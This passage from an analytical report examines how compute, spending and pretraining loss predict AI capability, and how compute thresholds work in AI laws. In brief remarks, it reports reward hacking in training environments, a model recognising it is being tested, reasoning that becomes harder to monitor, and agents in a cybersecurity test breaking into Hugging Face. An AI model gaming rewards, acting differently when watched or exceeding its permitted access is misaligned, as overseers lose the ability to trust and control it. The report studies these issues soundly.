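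Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but that figure is much less secure. It relies on comparing Llama 2-70B with GPT-4.5, and they use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁶, about a nineteenth as much. The logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers is 2.5 higher for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2-70B. With the higher compute estimate, compute alone accounts for a rise of 2.9, more than the whole improvement. With Epoch AI's estimate and the same slope, it accounts for about 1.9.

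The slope is uncertain too. Among the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute brought only about 60 percent of the gain seen in the full sample. With that slope and Epoch AI's estimate, compute accounts for 1.1 of the 2.5. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the uncertain estimates for closed models, compute remained the largest source of frontier gains. But they left out reasoning models, and adding ten of them made compute less important at the frontier.

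### Predicting trends over several years

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best results developers get from a given amount of pretraining compute can be predicted for later models. For each benchmark, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98 percent of the scores of finished models. They fitted it to one period and tested it on the next, using four periods, the last ending in March 2025.

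If only 95 percent of the newer models fall below the curve, its error is 3 percentage points. Across six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for curves based on compute and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. This is an improvement, but the flat line is a weaker baseline than release date because it allows for no progress over time.

On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the error stayed within 2 points from one period to the next. Competition mathematics was the main exception, because newer models beat the old curve too often. The researchers then tested about 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best results on most tasks, but again not on mathematics.

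How long a compute trend stays useful depends on what the benchmark tests. Over the period, the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3 to 94 percent on the mathematics benchmark, but only from about 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of the rise came from training on more tokens, which increases compute even when model size stays the same. A forecast for mathematics needs to include the date as well as compute, while one for broad knowledge can rely more on compute.

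### One developer's compute and spending

Comparing models from a single developer removes some differences in data and engineering, but only while the developer's methods stay the same. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated most time horizons from benchmark scores. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single shared slope for compute then explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. Adjusting for overtraining raised this to 95 percent. The comparison used only 30 data points, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

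Such a slope can fail when a developer changes its methods. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives o3 an AECI score of 149, 12 points above GPT-4.5, although o3 had the worse pretraining loss. A curve based on OpenAI's earlier pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

Whitfill and colleagues also come closest to testing money as a predictor. They used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates to reconstruct the company's spending on research computing from 2018 to 2025, then converted the dollars into operations using guesses about chips, prices and utilisation. Both compute and the time horizons of OpenAI's models rose in nearly straight lines over time on a logarithmic scale, so the date would fit just as well, as it does for models A to E in the invented example. The study also doesn't test money independently of compute, because the researchers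 calculated compute from spending.

A proper test would need the cost of many individual models, but companies rarely report spending by model. Analysts can estimate the cost of a final training run by multiplying its compute by a price that depends mainly on the date, but the estimate adds almost no information beyond compute and the date.

The uncertainty in such estimates is also larger than the difference the test has to detect. In the invented example, the predictions for model F from cost and from compute differed by only 3 points. The plausible cost of the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier ranged from $7 million to $34 million, and moving from one end of that range to the other would change a prediction on the same scale by about 13 points.

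Even accurate prices for final training runs wouldn't allow a fair test of money as a predictor. Paying twice as much per chip-hour doesn't produce a better model, so compute should predict capability better than those prices do. Money might predict capability better if the total also included experiments, staff and specialist data. To find out, researchers would need development budgets for several models released in the same year by companies that divided their spending differently between computing, people and data.

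## Checking inputs against pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting held-out text, provides a different check on the inputs because it measures a result of investment. It depends on compute, data and methods together, regardless of what the developer paid for them. If a developer uses five times as much compute to train on badly chosen text, the FLOP total and token count rise, but the loss may hardly fall.

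Anyone can measure the loss of a model whose parameters are public. Outsiders depend on the developer to report it for closed models, and until November 2026 the leading companies treated these figures as trade secrets.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of the base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining but not begun post-training. OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37 percent chance, and Astra gives it 47 percent.

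Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A computer can store a token in one bit if a model gave it a probability of one half, in two bits if the probability was a quarter, and so on. OpenAI's code would take about 1.43 bits per token with GPT-3.5 as the predictor and about 1.10 with Astra. To compress code that well, a model has to learn regularities ranging from the rules of the programming language to what a function is probably meant to do. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through this kind of progress.

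He therefore wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure. As 机器之心 summarises the case, loss covers a broad range of abilities in a single number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's prediction of further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

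Pachocki adds that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, which limits the value of the warning. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's pretraining losses fell slowly for three years and then quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second begins in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

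Capability scores did not speed up to match. METR found no break at that time in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI. Growth in OpenAI's scores on Anthropic's AECI even slowed. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's score rose by 22 points, or about 24 points a year, while the loss fell by only 0.002. Between o3 and Astra in November 2026, it rose by 27.4 points, or about 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. The first period includes the one-time jump from reasoning training, but a sevenfold acceleration in anything closely tied to capability should still have been visible in the second period's scores.

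How sharp the break looks also depends on which models one counts. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a loss of 0.876, the lowest of any OpenAI model before 2026. OpenAI then went back to base models with higher losses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. Including such models flattens METR's first line and makes the break look sharper. If one counts only the best model to date, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra, so the rate increased but did not double.

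### Why the loss fell faster

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The held-out dataset is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and contains only code, which developers have emphasised more in recent training.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not be adjusted for this. If the new tokenizer fits 5 percent more code into each token, the loss per token rises by 5 percent even though the model predicts the code equally well. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to 0.861 on the old scale. That difference equals about two years of progress at the earlier rate, so without an adjustment the 2022–2025 trend could look much flatter than it was. The tokenizer change could not have caused the fall in 2026, because OpenAI made it two years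 earlier.

A test on open models makes the worry about code look less serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the relationship between loss and capability changed little depending on which set was used. The test doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the open developers did.

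A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned, and used a supply of chips that had grown faster than its training runs. The largest runs take an estimated three to four months, which leaves enough time for another step up between Spud and Astra. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation but thinks any alternative has to improve on it, and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

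If gw is right, much of the break reflects investment from 2024 and 2025 that reached the models late. The smaller acceleration among OpenAI's best models fits this account, since OpenAI had already reached 0.876 with GPT-4.5 a year before the break.

The third possibility is that research became faster, perhaps because AI systems now do some of it. METR's evidence for this comes from Anthropic, not OpenAI, and the doubling of progress it found there would not by itself make the loss fall seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027. This is a forecast and does not describe what happened in February 2026.

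Delayed work therefore seems the most likely main cause, with faster research contributing somewhat. The next few models will provide a better test, because faster research should keep the loss falling steeply even after the backlog runs out. At the new rate, the loss would fall from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in under three months, compared with about seventeen months at the old rate.

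### Why capability scores did not follow

None of these explanations accounts for the missing acceleration in the ECI. Techkoll reports that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed in a research note of 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output. A reasoning model that checks its work well and tries other approaches gains a lot from thousands of extra tokens, while one that repeats itself gains little. The ECI and the MCI both let models use output flexibly, so this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes.

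According to the note, the balance between the two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time. This could hide the break. Suppose, for example, that capability rises by 16 points a year throughout. Before 2026, 2 of those points come from better prediction and 14 from better use of output. After the break, the contribution from prediction rises sevenfold to 14 points, and the contribution from use of output falls to 2.

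The example also shows that the hypothesis awkwardly requires gains from using output to shrink at about the time that gains from prediction grow, and by a similar amount. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, or if the easiest improvements in reasoning ran out. Nobody has published evidence of either. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and this one offers a possible explanation, not a confirmed one.

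### GPT-4.5 and o3

The first half of METR's hypothesis, that scores can rise without a fall in loss, has much better support. On 4 December Kaplan replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf, and his central evidence came from OpenAI's own models. The table adds the public ECI scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| Model | Release | Base model's loss | AECI | Public ECI |
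|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost exactly the same loss, which supports the earlier guess that o1 is GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. But o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scores 22 points higher with a loss only 0.002 lower.

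GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four models but ranks third in capability on the AECI. The public index puts the four in the same order, which is a useful check because Anthropic runs the AECI and tests OpenAI's models only in their public configuration. The public index's confidence intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap.

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much the AECI rises as loss falls. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. At that rate, o3's slightly lower loss accounts for less than 1 point of its 22-point lead over GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning and longer answers must account for nearly all the rest.

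This rate doesn't hold for later models. Astra's loss is 0.141 below o3's, so at this rate it should score about 50 points higher, but the actual difference is 27.4. The same drop in loss therefore doesn't always correspond to the same gain in capability, even within one company and on one set of code.

Pretraining loss is an awkward basis for a limit on development. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

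### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan also published Anthropic's losses, going back to Claude 1 in March 2023. 机器之心 lists them with the AECI scores, although it misdates Fable 5.2 to September, two months before Anthropic introduced the model:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
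| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Over the longer term, scores rise as loss falls, but this often doesn't hold between neighbouring models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than 3.5 Sonnet, although its loss was no lower. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, with a loss 0.002 lower. The unreleased model from August has a loss 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's but scores only 1.2 points higher, perhaps because it had less post-training.

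In a comment on these figures added to its November analysis, METR said that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. Among released models, however, loss fell by about 0.027 a year between Claude 1 (0.313) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 0.022 a year between Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) and Fable 5.2 in November. Using the unreleased model from November as the end point raises the second rate to about 0.043. If AI assistance had sped up pretraining research equally at both companies, Anthropic's loss should show a clearer speedup in 2026.

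### Why 0.225 is not better than 0.732

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared. Repetitive code with standard headers and long lists of settings is much easier to predict than a new algorithm. Anthropic's best loss is less than a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its models predict text three times as well.

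The companies also split text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,500-character passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −300. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 400 tokens and the second's splits it into 600, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. The second developer would reach a limit on loss per token first, although its model is no better.

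Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this part of the problem, giving 0.20 for both models. OpenAI staff said soon after the proposal that such an adjustment would not be difficult, and Ivanov made one for the 19 open models. Agreeing on the text is harder, because a shared dataset can end up in training data once it is public, and a model that has memorised the text will have a misleadingly low loss. Developers would need fresh text for each comparison, or an outside evaluator who keeps the text secret and has access to every base model.

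### How developers could game a limit on loss

Developers have little reason to distort a private research measure, but under a binding limit they would have reason to make their loss look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise.

A much smaller flaw, such as giving one token in every thousand a probability of about one in ten trillion, would raise a model's average loss by 0.03. That would hide the whole difference between Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model, and the developer could repair the flaw in post-training.

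Kaplan's examples are less blatant. A developer could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) declines at the end of pretraining. It could also add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format that was uncommon in the training data. None of these changes has to make the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A developer has more to lose by making a model look worse on the ECI, because it must either sell a worse product or lie about the scores, and an auditor might catch the lie.

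Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage on a known dataset. The two views are compatible if an auditor can inspect the training run, since sabotage leaves traces there, but a published loss figure alone would deserve little trust.

A limit could also redirect investment even if developers complied with it. Kaplan expects that they would put smaller base models through more intense reinforcement learning, and might move next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Kaplan reports that four Claude models from the same generation behaved better in automated audits the stronger their base model was. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable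 5.2.

As Kaplan says, that evidence is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or another model to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve as well.

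### What loss reveals about the inputs

Comparing loss with compute would be the most useful way to judge claims about investment. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes OpenAI's curve had training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but the company has not published those figures. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4.5 used about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o. Its loss was 0.028 lower, which gives a rough estimate of a 0.038 fall in loss for every tenfold increase in compute.

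Reducing loss from GPT-4.5's level to Astra's 0.761 at the same rate would take about a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute, or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. OpenAI's entire stock of chips, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, would need roughly ten years for that. Larger runs therefore cannot explain the whole fall in loss, and better methods, better data or a mix with more code must have contributed a great deal. The rate comes from only two models, and if GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently, the true requirement would be far lower. Even a tenth of the estimated compute would take the whole stock about a year.

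Investment in pretraining can achieve something even when the loss stays flat. An overtrained small model can match the loss of a larger one, so a developer that worked for two years on making its base models smaller could have a flat loss curve and a much cheaper product. This may explain some of OpenAI's apparent lack of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Ivanov's study gives the best available estimate of how much improvement in capability pretraining loss doesn't measure. It covers 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date, which together explained 90 percent of the variation in ECI. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points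 a year, so about half of their progress (52 percent, with an interval from 35 to 75) came without an improvement in loss.

If the same were true of closed models, freezing the loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over so directly. Under a freeze, developers would put all their resources into post-training and inference, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than it has been so far.

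## Using a measure in a forecast or a law

Forecasters and lawmakers have to choose a measure before they see the models it will apply to. The right choice depends on what they want to know.

A developer planning its next training run should start from training compute. If it keeps the data and methods the same, it can fit a curve to its own smaller runs and extend that curve to the larger budget, as Apple's researchers did. Kaplan notes that developers can also use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

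The compute used in a single training run is a much worse guide to how fast a developer will advance over several years, as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 showed. Forecasting that progress requires the developer's total research compute and an estimate of its research labour, since both help it find better methods.

Money is the measure to use when judging whether a company can afford to compete, and the amount it needs depends on what it already knows. A company with DeepSeek's full recipe for V3 would need only the $5.6 million for the final training run, while one without it would probably need several times as much for computing, plus money for staff and data.

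The cost of using a capability and the cost of creating it fall at different rates. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of training a model that matches an existing one may fall faster. The median catch-up estimate is that the compute required drops 16-fold a year. If that holds and operations per dollar rise 1.49-fold a year, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost roughly $4 million a year later, about a 24-fold drop.

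### A forecast from spending to capability

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long the best models will take to gain 20 points on the ECI, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The calculation has four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Spending on final training runs grows 2.7-fold a year. This assumes that investors and customers keep paying, and that final runs keep the same share of the budget.
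2. Operations per dollar grow 1.49-fold a year, so training compute grows fourfold. This assumes that rental prices follow chip performance, which they may not do in a shortage.
3. Efficiency triples every year, so effective compute grows 12-fold. This assumes that the older estimate of algorithmic progress still holds and that new methods help equally at every scale.
4. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 points, as it did within Meta's Llama families. This assumes that the slope also holds for newer models with much more reinforcement learning.

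The result is about 10 points a year, so a gain of 20 points takes two years.

Better methods are easy to count twice in the last step. In a simple plot of frontier capability against training compute, capability rises about 19 points per tenfold increase in compute, and that slope already includes the effect of better methods. Applying it to effective compute, which also includes that effect, would give about 21 points a year, twice the correct result.

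Now let growth in spending fall to 1.34-fold a year, so that compute only doubles. What happens next depends on whether efficiency keeps improving at the old rate:

| Scenario | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Points a year | Time to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 10.0 | 2.0 years |
| Compute doubles, efficiency unaffected | 3-fold | 6-fold | 7.2 | 2.8 years |
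| Compute doubles, efficiency slows in proportion | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 5.0 | 4.0 years |

In the second scenario, a given gain takes ln 12 ÷ ln 6 = 1.39 times as long. In the third, growth in both compute and efficiency halves on a logarithmic scale, from 4-fold to 2-fold for compute and from 3-fold to √3-fold (about 1.7-fold) for efficiency, so the same gain takes twice as long.

These percentages don't depend on the slope in the fourth step. If the slowdown doesn't affect efficiency, they do depend on the efficiency estimate. For example, if efficiency grew sixfold a year, the delay would be 28 percent instead of 39. If efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, the time doubles whatever the estimate. The forecaster therefore mainly needs to know whether efficiency depends on growth in compute.

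### Why a slowdown in compute might slow everything

Whitfill and colleagues argued in November 2025 that it does. Their model of METR's time horizon has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. E is the compute a developer uses for experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

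Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E stayed the same, each improvement would raise A and make the next one harder, and growth would fade towards zero. Growth stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments and final runs keep fixed shares of research compute, so halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rates of both A and C. They infer that F is a power law because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. With their exponent of 0.454, every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to compute's growth rate, as in the third row of the table.

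The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025, and assumes that operations per dollar will keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028, then slows. A one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years.

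More demanding milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. Diminishing returns would make the delays longer still. Whitfill and colleagues found that the largest models in their data gained slightly less from extra compute. When they built this into the forecast, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that research labour, whether human or AI, never limits progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. They acknowledge that the assumption is open to dispute, and say their model is accurate only until such a process begins.

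They also tried adding human staff, using a 1.6-fold yearly increase at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The change is small because the number of staff grows slowly, but AI labour can grow much faster. If labour grew tenfold a year, with the same constants, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold would reduce the growth of the time horizon by only about 28 percent. That estimate is still optimistic, because AI researchers run on chips and a shortage of compute would limit their number.

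### What has happened since

The premise of steady growth had already begun to fail when Whitfill and colleagues published their forecast. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. A fixed power law can't account for this acceleration if compute kept growing at its old rate.

Time horizons are also ahead of the forecast's trend line. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. If horizons doubled every seven months, the old rate, they would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2028, not 2029. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough that the date could be anywhere from late 2026 to early 2029.

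METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, which it tentatively attributes mostly to AI assistance. This finding is the most direct challenge to the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which such a doubling would require research compute to grow 16-fold a year instead of fourfold. Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown only about fourfold a year, so the model could explain the speed-up only if Anthropic had moved an enormous share of its chips from serving customers to research.

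Anthropic's Sam McCandlish similarly thinks progress may keep accelerating as AI takes on more research into algorithms, even if training runs grow little, IT之家 reports. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, also thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

The model's main input is all research compute, so the low compute totals of Anthropic's final runs don't contradict it by themselves, but they do make the assumption of fixed shares doubtful. Suppose final runs use a tenth of research compute, and their compute doubles each year while compute for experiments quadruples. With the constants that Whitfill and colleagues use, their simple rule would then overstate growth in the time horizon by about 28 percent.

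The 2026 evidence makes a doubling of the delay less likely than it seemed in 2025, but it doesn't show that efficiency is independent of compute. A reasonable forecast would put the effect of this slowdown between a 28 percent delay and a doubling. Faster AI research could also hide the effect completely, since progress might speed up and still be slower than it would have been with more chips.

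### Thresholds in current laws

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have high-impact capabilities, and their developers face stricter duties. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold for these duties. The act sets no minimum revenue or cost for them.

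California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

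Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the changes included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, along with any model distilled from one. The amended version drops the cost test and the distillation clause and adopts California's definitions.

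| Rule | Compute line | Revenue or spending test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue, for the additional duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue, for the additional duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposed June 2026 |

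Dropping the cost test made New York's rule more stable. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. At $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $69 million and fall outside the original law, although the model would be no less dangerous.

Dropping the distillation clause left a gap for student models trained with little compute. If a teacher took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and its student took 4 percent as much, the ratio for Llama 4 Maverick, the student would use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold in both states.

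Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress may replace all three state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set national duties that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that both this bill and a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override the state frontier laws.

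### The case for 10²⁵

Anthropic (2026) called for the lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover developers that meet both conditions in the table: training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and passing either the revenue or the spending test. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because dangerous models may eventually need less compute.

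When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. According to IT之家, McCandlish now says that this threshold alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it left the July 2026 Hugging Face incident outside the law. In that incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Most of Anthropic's own 2026 releases fell below SB 53's compute threshold, so the law did not require transparency reports for them. Training a single model above that threshold would still make Anthropic a large frontier developer, but its safety framework would have to cover only the models that exceeded it. McCandlish accepts that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

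The investor David Sacks objects that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which also sets its threshold at 10²⁵, would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. The revenue and spending thresholds in the June framework largely resolve this problem, since a company that can only just afford such a run is unlikely to meet either threshold.

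A harder problem is that any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this takes 15 months, and at the 16-fold catch-up rate it takes only 10 months. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore offsets at most about two years of progress.

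California has a weak procedure for revising its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the number. The department has to favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

### Compute, capability and spending tests

A compute threshold can apply before training ends, because a developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use. SB 53 covers developers that have begun training a model and intend to cross the law's threshold. Very large runs are also hard to hide, since performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. Verifying the exact total is much harder without the developer's records. Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus 4, for example, was off by a factor of four.

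The same disclosure worries people who want to base international agreements on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

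Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, and they cover distilled and unusually efficient models. Their main weakness is that most of the evidence comes only after much or all of the training. By then the developer has the model and could use it internally, or someone could steal it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warns that rules based on capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to fill this role.

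Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is becoming especially difficult. Companies justify releases partly with tests that put an upper bound on risk, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few such tests remain. A model that fails a hard test is probably below the dangerous level of ability, but a perfect score doesn't show how far above that level the model might be. The essay suggests using unsolved research problems instead. These would leave some room to measure stronger models, but a law would still need a way to estimate the risk of a cyberattack from a model's success on a mathematics problem.

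Limits on pretraining loss have similar weaknesses. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge these limits useful but worse than other ways of slowing development.

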